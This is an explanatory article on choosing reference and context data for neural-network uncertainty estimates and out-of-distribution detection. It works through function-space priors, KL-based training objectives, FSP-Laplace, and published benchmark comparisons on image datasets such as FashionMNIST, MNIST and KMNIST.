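# Choosing reference and context data for neural network uncertainty estimates when no out-of-distribution examples are available

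## What are reference and context data, and why does an uncertainty estimate need them?

Out-of-distribution detection is the branch of machine learning that deals with inputs unlike a model's training data. A neural network returns an answer for any input in the right format, even when no correct answer exists. Researchers therefore attach an uncertainty estimate to the answer. This number should be low for familiar inputs and high for unfamiliar ones, so that a person knows when to step in. Most ways of computing it depend on a dataset that someone must choose.

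A common test case uses FashionMNIST, a collection of greyscale pictures of clothing in ten classes. Suppose a classifier trained on it receives a handwritten 7 from MNIST, a collection of digits in the same format. The classifier outputs a probability for each of the ten classes, adding up to one, and has no class for "not clothing". It may well assign a high probability to trousers if the 7 has a long downstroke. A good uncertainty estimate would be high for the 7 and low for a real pair of trousers. Rudner, Chen and colleagues (2023) ran this test on a conventionally trained network in *Tractable Function-Space Variational Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks*. The network classified about 92% of the clothing correctly, but when they compared a random digit with a random garment, the digit had the higher uncertainty only about 87% of the time.

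### Unfamiliar inputs and missing knowledge

An in-distribution (ID) input comes from the same source as the training data. An out-of-distribution (OOD) input comes from a different source, so the model's prediction for it may be unfounded. The difference is clear between images of digits and images of trousers, but OOD has no universal mathematical definition. *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks* (D'Angelo and Henning, 2021) points this out and settles for calling an input OOD if it is improbable or impossible under the distribution that produced the training data.

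Inputs can also be unfamiliar in different ways. The survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) separates covariate shift, where the inputs look different (a pencil sketch of a boot), from semantic shift, where the inputs belong to a new class (a digit). Researchers also call data near-OOD or far-OOD depending on how closely it resembles the training set, but they don't always classify the same data the same way. For models trained on the photo collection ImageNet, Valdenegro-Toro's lecture notes (2026) in *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* list the nature photographs of iNaturalist as near-OOD, while *probly* (2026), a paper on uncertainty-aware machine learning, lists them as far-OOD.

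Epistemic uncertainty comes from having too little data, while aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise in the data themselves. If a picture is so blurred that it could show a shirt or a pullover, more training pictures will not resolve the uncertainty. The uncertainty about the digit is epistemic, because the training set contained nothing like it. *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning* (2025) explains that OOD detection has become a standard proxy test for epistemic uncertainty because a model should have more of it in a domain it has never seen.

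Reasoning correctly from the data doesn't guarantee high uncertainty on unfamiliar inputs. D'Angelo and Henning illustrate this with a thought experiment in which a model allows only two hypotheses, the functions g and h, which disagree at every input. The data come from g, and only from a limited range of inputs. A few observations are enough to rule out h, and then no epistemic uncertainty remains at any input, even far outside that range. To be uncertain there, the model also needs enough rival hypotheses that fit the training data and disagree elsewhere, and whether it has them depends on its initial assumptions.

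For a large neural network, nobody can compute epistemic uncertainty exactly, since that would mean weighing every setting of the weights compatible with the data. Practitioners use an uncertainty surrogate instead: a computable score or auxiliary model that stands in for the quantity they cannot compute. The distance to the nearest training example can serve as one. So can the disagreement among several networks trained from different random starting points, known as an ensemble. (The phrase has an older and narrower use. Achanta and Tagasovska (2021), in *Uncertainty Surrogates for Deep Learning*, applied it to the activations of a network's second-to-last layer, which they trained to match a fixed pattern for each class.)

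### Putting beliefs on functions

Much of the mathematics in this field is Bayesian. A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over its weights instead of one fixed value for each. The distribution before training is the prior, and the distribution after accounting for the data is the posterior. Exact posteriors are too hard to compute for large networks, so methods approximate them with simpler distributions. They commonly measure how close two distributions q and p are with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of log(q/p) over draws from q. It is zero when the distributions are identical and grows as they become more different.

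A prior on weights is hard to interpret, because no one has a considered opinion about weight number 40,312. Some researchers state their prior beliefs about the network's outputs instead, which makes it a function-space prior. The standard tool for this is the Gaussian process (GP), a probability distribution over functions. A mean function gives the expected output at each input, and a kernel gives the strength of the correlation between the outputs at any two inputs. For inputs on a line, a popular kernel is

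k(x, x') = exp(−(x − x')² / 2ℓ²)

where ℓ, the length-scale, sets how quickly the correlation fades with distance. With ℓ = 1, it is 0.61 at a distance of 1, 0.14 at a distance of 2 and 0.01 at a distance of 3.

If a GP has variance 1 everywhere and is then given a single noise-free observation at x = 0, the variance remaining at any point x is 1 − k(x, 0)². This is 0 at the observation, 0.63 at a distance of 1, 0.98 at a distance of 2, and nearly 1 beyond that. The observation reduces uncertainty nearby and barely changes it farther away, which is what a detector needs.

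Neural networks don't behave this way by default. Ordinary training minimises the average error over the training distribution, and inputs outside that distribution don't contribute to the average. D'Angelo and Henning note that a network's uncertainty on those inputs is therefore uncontrolled unless the network is explicitly trained on OOD data. Making the network Bayesian does not reliably fix this. Infinitely wide Bayesian networks become GPs, but D'Angelo and Henning found that common architectures give kernels whose uncertainty doesn't track where the data lie.

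### Three jobs for a dataset

Data can enter an uncertainty estimate in three roles.

A reference set defines what is normal, and a detector measures new inputs against it. Lee and Kang (2026) stress in *Verdict Instability of OOD Scores under Reference Resampling* that such a detector gets all its information about in-distribution data from this set. A nearest-neighbour detector stores the set itself. A detector based on Mahalanobis distance, which is distance from a mean scaled by how much the data vary in each direction, estimates the mean and the variation from the set. Inputs closer to the reference set get lower out-of-distribution (OOD) scores. The training data often serve as the reference set. Because any reference set is a finite sample, a different sample would have produced somewhat different scores. Lee and Kang define an input's verdict instability as the standard deviation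 of its score when the reference set is resampled.

A context set consists of inputs, usually without labels, at which training pushes the model towards a prior belief. That belief is often high uncertainty, so the model's uncertainty is usually higher for inputs close to the context set. Rudner and colleagues draw fresh context sets during training from what they call a context distribution, which, according to *Function-Space Regularization in Neural Networks* (2023), covers a larger region of input space than one fixed set. *Well-Defined Function-Space Variational Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks via Regularized KL-Divergence* (Cinquin and Bamler, 2024) calls these inputs measurement points.

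Tuning data set the detector's threshold, the score above which it flags an input, and any other adjustable settings.

A one-dimensional example shows how reference and context data have opposing effects. All the clothing is at 0 on a line, and the handwritten 7 will later appear at 3. The designer, who doesn't know this, has one spare data point at 4 and must decide what to do with it.

If the point at 4 goes into the reference set, it counts as normal. The 7, which is at 3, then looks more familiar because the distance to its nearest reference point drops from 3 to 1. A GP that takes the point at 4 as an observation gives a similar result, with its variance at 3 falling from almost 1 to 0.63.

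If the point serves as context instead, the designer trains the network to keep the prior variance of 1 at position 4. Suppose ordinary training has left the variance there at 0.2. For two bell curves with the same mean and variances of 0.2 and 1, the KL divergence is about 0.40, and training that penalises this divergence will push the variance up. Because a reasonably smooth network can't change abruptly between positions 4 and 3, the variance at 3 tends to rise too, which makes the 7 look less familiar. A context point at 40 would probably have had no effect on the variance at 3.

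As tuning data, the point would leave the score of the 7 where it was and could only move the threshold.

*Contextual Similarity Distillation* (Zanger, Van der Vaart et al., 2025) is an exception to the usual description of context sets because it uses context data to make the uncertainty estimate more accurate, whether that raises or lowers it. It aims to predict the variance of an infinitely large ensemble using a single auxiliary network. For a given query, that network learns to predict the kernel similarity between the query and each training point. Its output at the query is then the amount by which the training data reduce the variance, and subtracting this from the prior variance gives the ensemble's variance. The calculation is exact for very wide networks under idealised training, provided the query is known beforehand. When it isn't, the auxiliary network trains on many context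 points that stand in for possible queries, and has to generalise to the real ones.

### How researchers score detection

The usual yardstick is AUROC, short for area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a random OOD input scores higher than a random ID input, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. (Some papers multiply it by 100.)

Suppose three garments have uncertainty scores of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6, and two digits have scores of 0.5 and 0.9. That makes six garment–digit pairs. The digit at 0.9 scores higher than all three garments, and the digit at 0.5 scores higher than every garment except the one at 0.6. Five of the six pairs are therefore in the right order, with the digit scoring higher, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

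The alternative is to fix a threshold and count correct decisions. With a threshold of 0.4, the detector flags both digits and wrongly flags one garment, for an accuracy of four out of five. At 0.7, accuracy is still four out of five, but the mistake is now a missed digit. At 0.95, it flags nothing and accuracy falls to three out of five. The AUROC is 0.83 in all three cases because it measures only how the scores are ordered, so it doesn't show where to set the threshold. Cinquin and Bamler report accuracy at a threshold learned from data, which is closer to what a deployed system does. But fitting a threshold to labelled examples of both kinds requires OOD examples, which a designer may not have. With ID data alone, a designer can still choose a threshold that, say, 95% of held-out garments score below. This controls the rate of false alarms, but the rate of missed anomalies remains unknown.

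A network with a high AUROC can also make bad errors on individual inputs. Valdenegro-Toro trained a network on MNIST digits and tested it on images of clothing. The AUROC was 0.97, but the network still gave some of the clothing very low uncertainty. An AUROC applies only to the pair of ID and OOD datasets used to measure it, so a high score on digits doesn't guarantee one on photographs of dogs. For this reason, *probly* averages near-OOD and far-OOD results separately.

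### The problem

A reference or context set must suit the region of input space where the detector will judge unfamiliar inputs, but the designer must choose the set without knowing that region.

A reference set can be too narrow or too broad. A detector built only on summer clothes flags every winter coat as an anomaly. If a few scanned price tags get into the clothing data, the detector starts to accept handwritten digits as normal. Context points far from the eventual anomalies may not change the model's uncertainty about them, and context points too close to the clothing data may make the model uncertain about clothing.

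Cinquin and Bamler note that measurement points can regularise the network everywhere only if they have some chance of falling in every region. For tables with a few columns, they draw the points uniformly. The space of possible images is far too large to cover this way. A picture in the MNIST format has 784 pixels, and even if each could only be black or white, there would be about 10²³⁶ possible pictures, nearly all of them resembling television static. Any context set small enough to use is a tiny, unrepresentative sample of that space. Rudner and colleagues accordingly describe the context distribution as a "problem-specific modeling choice". For their clothing classifier they used KMNIST, a set of handwritten Japanese characters. These characters are not digits, but they are far closer to digits than a random picture would be, and a designer with no reason to expect handwriting might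 have picked something else.

The dependence also appears outside image classification. *Surrogate Uncertainty for Black-box Visual Grounding* (2026) uses a held-out dataset to fit a surrogate to vision-language models that locate objects from a verbal description. The uncertainty estimates were usually best when that dataset matched the test distribution. A varied dataset often came second, so it may be a useful fallback when a matching one isn't available.

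When real OOD examples are available, one can instead train a classifier to distinguish them from ID data and test it on held-out examples from the same source. Valdenegro-Toro advises this only where the OOD data are well known and expected. Such a classifier will probably do well on the kind of anomaly it has seen and fail on others, because no set of training examples can cover everything that is not clothing.

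The two approaches can have similar formulas, since both may add a term to the training objective that raises uncertainty at chosen inputs. They differ in what the designer knows. Zanger and colleagues also test a version of their method that takes its context data from the evaluation distribution, which removes the problem of missing out-of-distribution examples. Without such access, a designer has to use proxy outliers, which are generated for the purpose or borrowed from another dataset to stand in for the missing anomalies. How well they work depends on how closely they resemble the real anomalies.

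## How do context points shape uncertainty away from the training data?

Proxy outliers used as context data affect the network through one term of the training objective, the formula that training maximises. We can work out from this formula where a context point can raise uncertainty and how far the effect reaches.

### The training objective

Most of these methods approximate the posterior by variational inference. The designer picks a manageable family of distributions, such as bell curves over the weights, and looks for the member q that is closest to the posterior in KL divergence. Nobody can compute that divergence directly, because the posterior is unknown, but Bayes' rule implies that

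log p(y) = E[log p(y | f)] − KL(q ‖ prior) + KL(q ‖ posterior)

Here y stands for the training labels, f for the function that the network computes, and E for an average over functions drawn from q. The left-hand side is the same for every q. Making KL(q ‖ posterior) small is therefore equivalent to making the rest of the right-hand side large, and the rest doesn't involve the posterior. Rudner and colleagues accordingly train their networks to maximise

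E[log p(y | f)] − KL(q ‖ prior)

where q and the prior are both distributions over functions.

The expected log-likelihood, E[log p(y | f)], is high when functions drawn from q fit the training labels, and it depends on those functions only at the training inputs. The KL divergence depends on them at every input, so if the training data are all images of clothes, only the KL divergence directly affects the uncertainty about a handwritten 7.

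A single input shows how the two parts balance. Suppose the prior there has mean 0 and variance 1, the labels have noise of variance 1, and the training set contains N examples at that input. If v is the variance of q there, the part of the objective that depends on v is

−Nv/2 − (v − 1 − ln v)/2

which is largest at v = 1/(N + 1). Nine examples give a variance of 0.1, and no examples give a variance of 1. Both are the exact Bayesian answers. In practice, though, a computer can evaluate the divergence only at a limited number of inputs, the context points. If this input isn't one of them, only −Nv/2 remains. That is largest at v = 0 when there are examples, and it doesn't depend on v when there are none.

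| Best variance at the input | With a context point there | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| Nine training examples | 0.1 | 0 |
| No training examples | 1 | any value |

An unanticipated input, such as a handwritten 7, has no training examples or context points near it. The objective does not constrain the variance there, so the variance depends on weights trained on other inputs. Context points also help among the training data, where they keep the variance from collapsing to zero.

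### From infinitely many inputs to a few

A function on a continuous input space has infinitely many outputs, so the divergence between two distributions over functions has no simple formula. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Functional Variational Bayesian Neural Networks*, reduced it to ordinary divergences. On any finite set of inputs X, the network's outputs form a list of numbers, and both q and the prior give that list an ordinary probability distribution. Sun and colleagues proved that

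KL(q ‖ prior) = sup over all finite X of KL(q on X ‖ prior on X)

The supremum, or sup, is the smallest number that none of these divergences exceeds.

The formula has to use sets of inputs because two distributions can agree at every single input and still differ. For example, under a GP prior with the kernel introduced earlier and ℓ = 1, outputs at inputs one unit apart have a correlation of 0.61. If q has the same mean and variance everywhere but no correlation between outputs at different inputs, the divergence is zero at any single input but 0.35 for two inputs one unit apart.

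Adding an input to a set never lowers the divergence, so larger sets come closer to the supremum. But the supremum is generally intractable because there are uncountably many sets, as Burt, Ober and colleagues (2020) point out in *Understanding Variational Inference in Function-Space*. Sun and colleagues replaced it with an average over random sets, which can mix training inputs with points drawn uniformly from some region. In *Scalable Uncertainty for Computer Vision with Functional Variational Inference*, Carvalho, Clark and colleagues (2020) combined the training inputs with a fixed number of extra ones. They concluded that getting reliable uncertainty on OOD inputs is a matter of choosing a meaningful prior over functions. That would hold for the exact divergence, but with a finite set the result also depends on which extra inputs the designer includes.

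Rudner and colleagues use a maximum instead of an average. At each training step they draw S sets of K context points from the context distribution, compute the divergence on each set and keep the largest value:

KL(q ‖ prior) ≈ max over i = 1, …, S of KL(q on Cᵢ ‖ prior on Cᵢ)

If three sets have divergences of 0.10, 0.25 and 0.40, the penalty is the largest value, 0.40, rather than the average, 0.25. That training step corrects the network only on the set where it departs most from the prior.

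### Linearising the network

Even on one context set, the divergence has no exact formula. A neural network is a nonlinear function of its weights, so a bell curve over the weights leads to a distribution of outputs whose density nobody can write down. Rudner and colleagues therefore approximate the network by a linear function of its weights w near their mean m:

f(x; w) ≈ f(x; m) + J(x)(w − m)

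The Jacobian J(x) lists how much the output at x changes per unit change in each weight. If the weights are Gaussian with covariance matrix V, the approximate outputs on a context set C are Gaussian too, with mean f(C; m) and covariance J(C) V J(C)ᵀ. The same reasoning applies to the prior, and the divergence between two Gaussians has an exact formula. For a single output, if q has mean a and variance v and the prior has mean b and variance s, it is

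½ [v/s + (a − b)²/s − 1 + ln(s/v)]

With equal means, v = 0.2 and s = 1, this gives 0.40, as in the earlier clothing example. If the network predicts 3 where the prior mean is 0, the divergence rises by 4.5. The penalty therefore pulls both the prediction towards the prior mean and the variance towards the prior variance.

The Jacobian also explains why a context point affects its neighbours. In a model with a single weight, f(x) = wx, the output variance at x is x² times the variance of w. If a context point at x = 4 raises the output variance there from 0.2 to 1, the variance of w rises from 0.0125 to 0.0625, and the output variance at x = 3 rises from 0.11 to 0.56. All inputs share the weight in this model, but in a network with millions of weights, a context point mainly changes the weights that influence the output at that point. The effect carries over to other inputs that depend on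 the same weights, so the designer doesn't directly choose how it spreads.

Computing the full output covariance takes a lot of computation for a large network, so Rudner and colleagues compute it only for the weights of the last layer and use one random draw of all the others. The linear approximation is more accurate when the weights have small variances. Rudner and colleagues use this approximation only for the divergence and make predictions with the original network. Cinquin and Bamler also use the linearised network in the log-likelihood, which made training more stable in their experiments.

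### Why the estimate is crude

Rudner and colleagues call their estimate of the supremum crude. Apart from linearisation error, it can only be too low, because the largest of S divergences cannot exceed the supremum over all sets. The penalty for departing from the prior is therefore too small. Drawing more sets helps, but it cannot reach regions where the context distribution has zero probability. Sets of K points can also miss differences that appear only in larger sets.

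The exact objective never exceeds log p(y), so it is called the evidence lower bound. An estimate of the objective that understates the divergence can exceed log p(y), so a high value no longer shows that q is close to the posterior. The estimate still pushes q towards the prior on the context sets, which is what Rudner and colleagues want from it. They chose the prior variance, the number of context points and the context distribution using the log-likelihood on a held-out tenth of the training set. For the clothing classifier, this criterion measures how well the model fits clothing, not how uncertain it is about digits.

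### The role of the prior

A context point raises uncertainty only if the prior is uncertain there. Suppose the prior variance at position 4 is 0.05 instead of 1, while the network's variance there is again 0.2. The divergence is now 0.81, and training reduces it by lowering the network's variance towards 0.05. The handwritten 7 at position 3 would then tend to look more familiar, the opposite of what the designer wanted.

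For their uncertainty experiments, Rudner and colleagues therefore chose a prior over weights that makes predictions highly uncertain wherever the context distribution can produce points. If the functions are smooth, predictions at nearby inputs are uncertain too. A designer who has relevant knowledge, such as from expert demonstrations of a robot's task or a network already trained on related data, can build that into the prior instead.

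Deriving the prior from a distribution over weights keeps the divergence finite. Passing two distributions over weights through the same network cannot make them easier to tell apart, so the divergence between the resulting distributions over functions is at most the divergence between the weight distributions. Cinquin and Bamler object that the designer must then go back to stating beliefs about weights. A GP prior would let the designer state beliefs about functions directly, for example that the variance is 1 everywhere and that correlations fade over a distance of about 1, but it makes the divergence infinite.

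### The infinite divergence and its repair

A linearised network with p weights can vary in at most p independent ways, while a typical GP can vary in infinitely many. On a set of more than p context points, some linear combination of the network's outputs therefore has zero variance under q but not under the prior. This makes the divergence on that set infinite, and hence the supremum as well.

An example with two outputs shows the effect. Under the prior, they are independent and each has variance 1. Under q, their sum has the same variance as under the prior, but their difference has a much smaller variance. If the variance of the difference is 1% of its prior value, the divergence is 1.8. If it is one ten-billionth of its prior value, the divergence is 11, and the divergence grows without limit as this variance approaches zero.

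Burt and colleagues showed that the objective of Sun and colleagues is not well defined with GP priors for this reason. Sun and colleagues added white noise to the outputs to keep the computation stable. Cinquin and Bamler build a similar correction into the definition by using a regularised KL divergence, which adds a constant γ > 0 to both covariances before comparing them. To estimate it on M measurement points, they add γM to every diagonal entry of both covariance matrices and then apply the usual formula for Gaussians. The result is always finite, and as γ shrinks it approaches the ordinary divergence wherever that exists.

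In the two-output example, suppose the difference has no variance under q. Adding 0.01 to the variance of each output, under both q and the prior, gives a divergence of 1.8, while adding 1 gives only 0.10. A large γ therefore weakens the prior. Cinquin and Bamler fixed γ at 10⁻¹⁰ and found that their method worked for a wide range of γ values.

The regularised divergence gives the context data a larger role than the original formula does. In the original, the supremum covers all inputs, and the context distribution serves only to estimate it. The regularised divergence depends on the measurement distribution by definition, because that distribution sets how much each region counts. The bound on the estimation error shrinks in proportion to 1/√M, but the value the estimate approaches still depends partly on which measurement distribution the designer chooses.

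### A penalty based on the kernel

*FSP-LAPLACE* (Cinquin, Pförtner and colleagues, 2024) avoids the divergence altogether. It uses a form of Laplace approximation, which first trains a network to a single best setting of its weights and then fits a Gaussian around that setting, with a width determined by the curvature of the objective. The training objective is the negative log-likelihood plus ½‖f − μ‖², where μ is the mean function of a GP prior and the norm is defined by the prior's kernel Σ. The norm is small for departures from μ that fit the kernel's assumptions, such as smoothness, and large for those that don't.

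The norm depends on the whole function and has no general formula for a neural network. Cinquin and colleagues estimate its square from a set C of context points:

(f(C) − μ(C))ᵀ Σ(C,C)⁻¹ (f(C) − μ(C))

The vector f(C) − μ(C) lists the network's departures from the prior mean at the context points, and Σ(C,C) contains the prior covariances between those points. Many functions take these values at C, and the expression equals the smallest squared norm among them. Since f − μ is one of these functions, the estimate cannot exceed the true squared norm of f − μ.

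For example, let the kernel be k with ℓ = 1, and suppose the network differs from the prior mean by k(x, 5), a bump of height 1 centred at 5. The true squared norm of this difference is k(5, 5) = 1. With a single context point at c, the penalty is k(c, 5)² = exp(−(c − 5)²).

| Position of context points | Penalty (true value: 1) |
|---|---|
| 5 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.37 |
| 4 and 6 | 0.65 |
| 3 | 0.02 |
| 0 | about 10⁻¹¹ |

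Suppose the bump represents unwarranted confidence at position 5, while all the clothing is at 0. A context point at 5 penalizes the bump strongly, so training tends to flatten it. If the context point is at 0 instead, flattening the bump would reduce the penalty by only about 10⁻¹¹, so the bump stays. The prior acts only near the context points, and the length-scale determines how near. With ℓ = 5, the bump k(x, 5) is wider, and a context point at 0 gives a penalty of 0.37.

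The experiments are consistent with this. When Cinquin and colleagues used a periodic kernel, their method produced functions that were periodic within the range of the context points. They also found that rough priors, under which functions change abruptly over short distances, need more context points than smooth ones. Cinquin and Bamler report the same for the regularised divergence.

### Few points for training, many for the covariance

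Each training step runs the network on every context point and solves a system of linear equations with one unknown per point, so the set has to be small. Cinquin and colleagues compensate by drawing a new set at every step. Drawing a hundred points per step for 10,000 steps gives a million inputs, and a bump that one set misses may lie close to a point in a later set.

The covariance of the Gaussian around the trained weights is different, because the method computes it only once, from a fixed context set. No later draw can fill a gap. The prior enters this calculation as a precision matrix for the weights, the inverse of a covariance matrix, which is approximately

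J(C)ᵀ Σ(C,C)⁻¹ J(C)

If moving the weights in some direction doesn't change the output at any context point, that direction has zero precision in this matrix. The algorithm discards such directions, which gives them zero variance. An input whose output depended only on them would have zero epistemic uncertainty, however far it was from the training data. Gaps in the context set can therefore make the model overconfident. To prevent exploding variances, the algorithm also removes unstable directions until the variance at each context point is no higher than under the prior, but this safeguard works only at the context points.

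Cinquin and colleagues therefore used far more context points for the covariance than for training. In experiments on Bayesian optimisation, which searches for the best input to an expensive function, they trained with 400 points and computed the covariance with 10,000. For images they used 25,000 for the covariance. Weber, Mucsányi and colleagues (2025), in *laplax Laplace Approximations with JAX*, include the method in a software library and also recommend small context sets for training, redrawn at every iteration, and a large one for the covariance. On problems with one or two input dimensions, however, Cinquin and colleagues got useful uncertainty estimates from only three or five context points, although these were too few to reproduce the prior accurately.

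### Context points with imaginary labels

*Function-Space Regularization in Neural Networks* derives a similar penalty in another way, which it calls function-space empirical Bayes. The method treats the context points as if they were training examples on which every class score should be zero. Bayes' rule combines these imaginary observations with an ordinary prior on the weights, and the result serves as the prior for the real training data. The penalty is

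(τ/2) Σₖ fₖ(C)ᵀ K⁻¹ fₖ(C) + (λ/2)‖w‖²

where Σₖ is a sum over classes, fₖ(C) lists the scores for class k on the context set, and τ and λ set the strength of the two parts. The matrix K plays the same role as Σ(C,C) in FSP-Laplace. It comes from the features of a network with random or pre-trained weights, so the designer doesn't have to specify a kernel.

When all class scores are zero, the classes have equal probabilities, which is the most uncertain prediction a classifier can make. If the network gives a context image a score of 6 for trousers and 0 for each of the other nine classes, the probability of trousers is 98%. If training lowers the trousers score to 1, that probability falls to 23%, and the part of the penalty that depends on the scores falls to 1/36 of its previous value for a single context image.

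The method treats the context set as a random variable with a prior distribution, p(C). The approximate posterior uses the same distribution for C, so the penalty simplifies to an average over context sets drawn from p(C). Drawing one new set per training step gives an unbiased estimate of this average. A severe departure from the prior that appears in only a few sets affects the average less than it affects the maximum, which Rudner and colleagues use.

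The method also fixes the variance of the weights at a tiny value, such as 10⁻²⁰, so the network is effectively deterministic. Its uncertainty about an unfamiliar image appears as nearly equal class probabilities rather than a spread of possible functions. In regression, the penalty pulls predictions towards zero, which is the average label if the labels are normalised. An average prediction doesn't by itself show that an input is unfamiliar, so this version is better suited to detecting unfamiliar inputs with classifiers.

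### Where to put the context points

The prior acts mainly around the context points, so Cinquin and colleagues advise designers to cover with them all the inputs the model might plausibly receive in deployment. *Function-Space Regularization in Neural Networks* recommends covering as much of the region relevant to the problem as possible, which for a general image classifier is the space of natural images. The designer still has to guess which inputs are plausible.

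For tables of numbers, the guess is a range for each column. Rudner and colleagues draw values uniformly between the smallest and largest in the training data. Cinquin and colleagues extend that range by half its width on each side. If the training data contain patients aged 20 to 60, the narrower rule puts context points between 20 and 60, and the wider one between 0 and 80. Only the wider rule covers a patient aged 75. But it doubles the range of every column, so in a table with ten columns only one context point in 1,024 falls within the original range on all ten.

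Images have far too many dimensions for this approach. For the covariance, Cinquin and colleagues use a Halton sequence, a list of points that fills a space more evenly than random draws. 25,000 points cannot literally cover the space of 784-pixel images, although they describe such sequences as covering high-dimensional spaces effectively.

With ℓ = 1, the points would be almost completely isolated under the kernel penalty. If two pictures consist of independent pixels with values spread uniformly between 0 and 1, the squared distance between them averages about 131, so a context point at one would give a penalty of only about 10⁻⁵⁷ for a bump centred on the other. A length-scale of 10 would raise the penalty to 0.27, but this assumes that the network should give similar outputs for two unrelated pictures of static. Cinquin and colleagues acknowledge that it is still unclear how to find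 good function-space priors for such high-dimensional inputs.

With images, researchers therefore often take context points from an existing dataset and rely on the network's shared weights to extend the effect to other images. *Function-Space Regularization in Neural Networks* suggests using a related dataset, corrupted copies of the training data, or even an unaltered subset of the training data. An unaltered subset covers the inputs expected in deployment only if those inputs resemble the training data, in which case there is little need for a detector.

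## How much does the choice of context data change detection?

Depending on the training method, changing only the context distribution can remove nearly all of a detector's errors, have no effect, or make detection slightly worse. Three papers from before 2025 contain such comparisons, all with image classifiers that are small by current standards.

### Plain colours or real images

Rudner and colleagues trained each of their classifiers with two different context distributions. One consisted of monochrome images, each made by drawing a random pixel value from the training images for each colour channel and filling the image with it. The other was an existing dataset of real images. They used KMNIST, the Japanese characters, for the clothing classifier. For a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, which contains photographs of ten kinds of animals and vehicles, they used CIFAR-100, which has photographs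 of 100 other kinds of things.

They tested the clothing classifier on MNIST digits and on NotMNIST, which contains letters in various fonts. They tested the CIFAR-10 classifier on SVHN, which contains photos of house numbers. The table gives the AUROC in per cent, averaged over ten training runs.

| Training data | Unfamiliar inputs | Ordinary network | Monochrome context | Real-image context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
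| FashionMNIST | MNIST | 87.0 | 96.2 | 99.8 |
| FashionMNIST | NotMNIST | 74.9 | 95.0 | 97.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 94.7 | 94.8 | 98.1 |

The gains from real images are large in terms of errors, though they look small in the scores, which are already close to 100. A random digit had lower uncertainty than a random garment about 3.8% of the time with monochrome context and 0.2% of the time with KMNIST. For house numbers, the error rate fell from 5.2% to 1.9%. All three gains are at least three times their standard errors, but the standard errors reflect only the randomness of training, not how well a different set of characters would have worked.

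For the clothing classifier, detection was much better than with the ordinary network, even with plain-coloured squares as context data. Some of that improvement comes from Bayesian training itself. Mean-field variational inference, a standard Bayesian method that gives each weight an independent bell curve and uses no context data, scored 93.1 on MNIST and 88.9 on NotMNIST. On CIFAR-10, plain-coloured squares were no better than ordinary training, and the whole gain came from switching to CIFAR-100 as context data. An ensemble of ordinary networks without context data scored 98.0 there, so switching to CIFAR-100 helped about as much as training several networks instead of one.

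The switch to KMNIST changed both the type of unfamiliar image and the mix of context points. In the monochrome runs on clothing, half of the context points were garments from the current training batch, and the KMNIST runs left these out. For CIFAR-10, the proportions that Rudner and colleagues give add up to 150%, so the mixture is unclear.

### Noise, shuffled pixels or handwriting

Cinquin and Bamler compared three context distributions under three training methods, all with the same network architecture. The methods were their own GFSVI, which uses the regularised KL divergence; the earlier FVI, by Sun and colleagues; and TFSVI, by Rudner and colleagues, which Cinquin and Bamler implemented themselves from the published description. GFSVI and FVI use Gaussian process priors, while TFSVI uses a prior over weights.

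Their first context distribution, called "noise" below, was half training images and half images of uniformly random pixels. The second used shuffled pixels, with each pixel taken from the same position in a randomly chosen training image. A shuffled digit is therefore black at the edges and speckled in the middle. Cinquin and Bamler credit this recipe to Rudner and colleagues, but Rudner and colleagues' own paper describes single-coloured images. The third was KMNIST.

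They trained models on digits and tested them on clothing, and vice versa. The uncertainty score was the entropy of the class probabilities, which is 0 when one class has all the probability and about 2.30 when all ten classes are equally likely. Cinquin and colleagues ran the same kind of test on FSP-Laplace, comparing KMNIST with pure noise. Both papers report the share of inputs that the best single threshold correctly classifies as familiar or unfamiliar, averaged over five runs.

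| Models trained on MNIST, tested on clothing | Noise | Shuffled pixels | KMNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| GFSVI | 0.921 | 0.868 | 0.980 |
| FVI | 0.894 | 0.863 | 0.891 |
| TFSVI | 0.887 | 0.861 | 0.893 |
| FSP-Laplace | 0.895 | – | 0.977 |

| Models trained on FashionMNIST, tested on digits | Noise | Shuffled pixels | KMNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| GFSVI | 0.853 | 0.867 | 0.997 |
| FVI | 0.925 | 0.842 | 0.975 |
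| TFSVI | 0.802 | 0.800 | 0.779 |
| FSP-Laplace | 0.797 | – | 0.994 |

The choice of context data matters most for the clothing models. GFSVI gets 147 of 1,000 images wrong with noise as context and 3 wrong with KMNIST. The same change reduces FSP-Laplace's errors from 203 to 6.

With an unsuitable context set, these methods can lose their advantage over simpler ones. FSP-Laplace with noise scored 0.895 and 0.797, while an ordinary Laplace approximation, which needs no context data, scored 0.907 and 0.801. GFSVI with shuffled pixels scored 0.868 on the digit models, below the 0.928 that Cinquin and Bamler measured for mean-field variational inference. Neither kind of synthetic image is reliably better, since noise worked better than shuffled pixels for GFSVI on the digit models but worse on the clothing models.

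In the FSP-Laplace experiment, Cinquin and colleagues varied the context points only during training and always used Halton points for the covariance. The gain from using KMNIST as context must therefore have come through the trained weights, presumably because the training penalty made the class scores at context images nearly equal. This fits the entropies they observed with KMNIST context, which were close to 0 for most familiar images and close to the maximum of 2.30 for most unfamiliar ones.

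Better detection sometimes came with worse calibration. With GFSVI on clothing, switching from noise to KMNIST left classification accuracy at about 91% but doubled the expected calibration error, the average gap between a model's confidence and its actual accuracy, from 0.020 to 0.042. Neither FSP-Laplace nor the clothing classifier of Rudner and colleagues showed such an increase. GFSVI's likelihood on familiar data also got worse with KMNIST, so a designer who picked the context set by validation likelihood would have favored noise.

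### Methods that did not gain

Of the eight comparisons between noise and KMNIST in the two tables, five show a clear gain. FVI and TFSVI show no real change on the digit models, and TFSVI got worse on the clothing models, falling from 0.802 to 0.779. That drop is about twice its standard error, so it could be due to chance, but the result rules out a gain like the others.

This is hard to square with the results of Rudner and colleagues, who reported an AUROC of 99.8% for the same method, the same context set and the same pair of datasets. The difference in yardstick can't explain it. If a detector has an AUROC of A and the test contains equal numbers of familiar and unfamiliar inputs, some threshold must classify at least

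1 − √((1 − A)/2)

of them correctly. For A = 0.998 this is 0.968, far above 0.779. The trained networks must have behaved differently. Cinquin and Bamler used an extra convolutional layer, another optimiser and early stopping, and they wrote their own code. Neither paper tests which of these differences matters.

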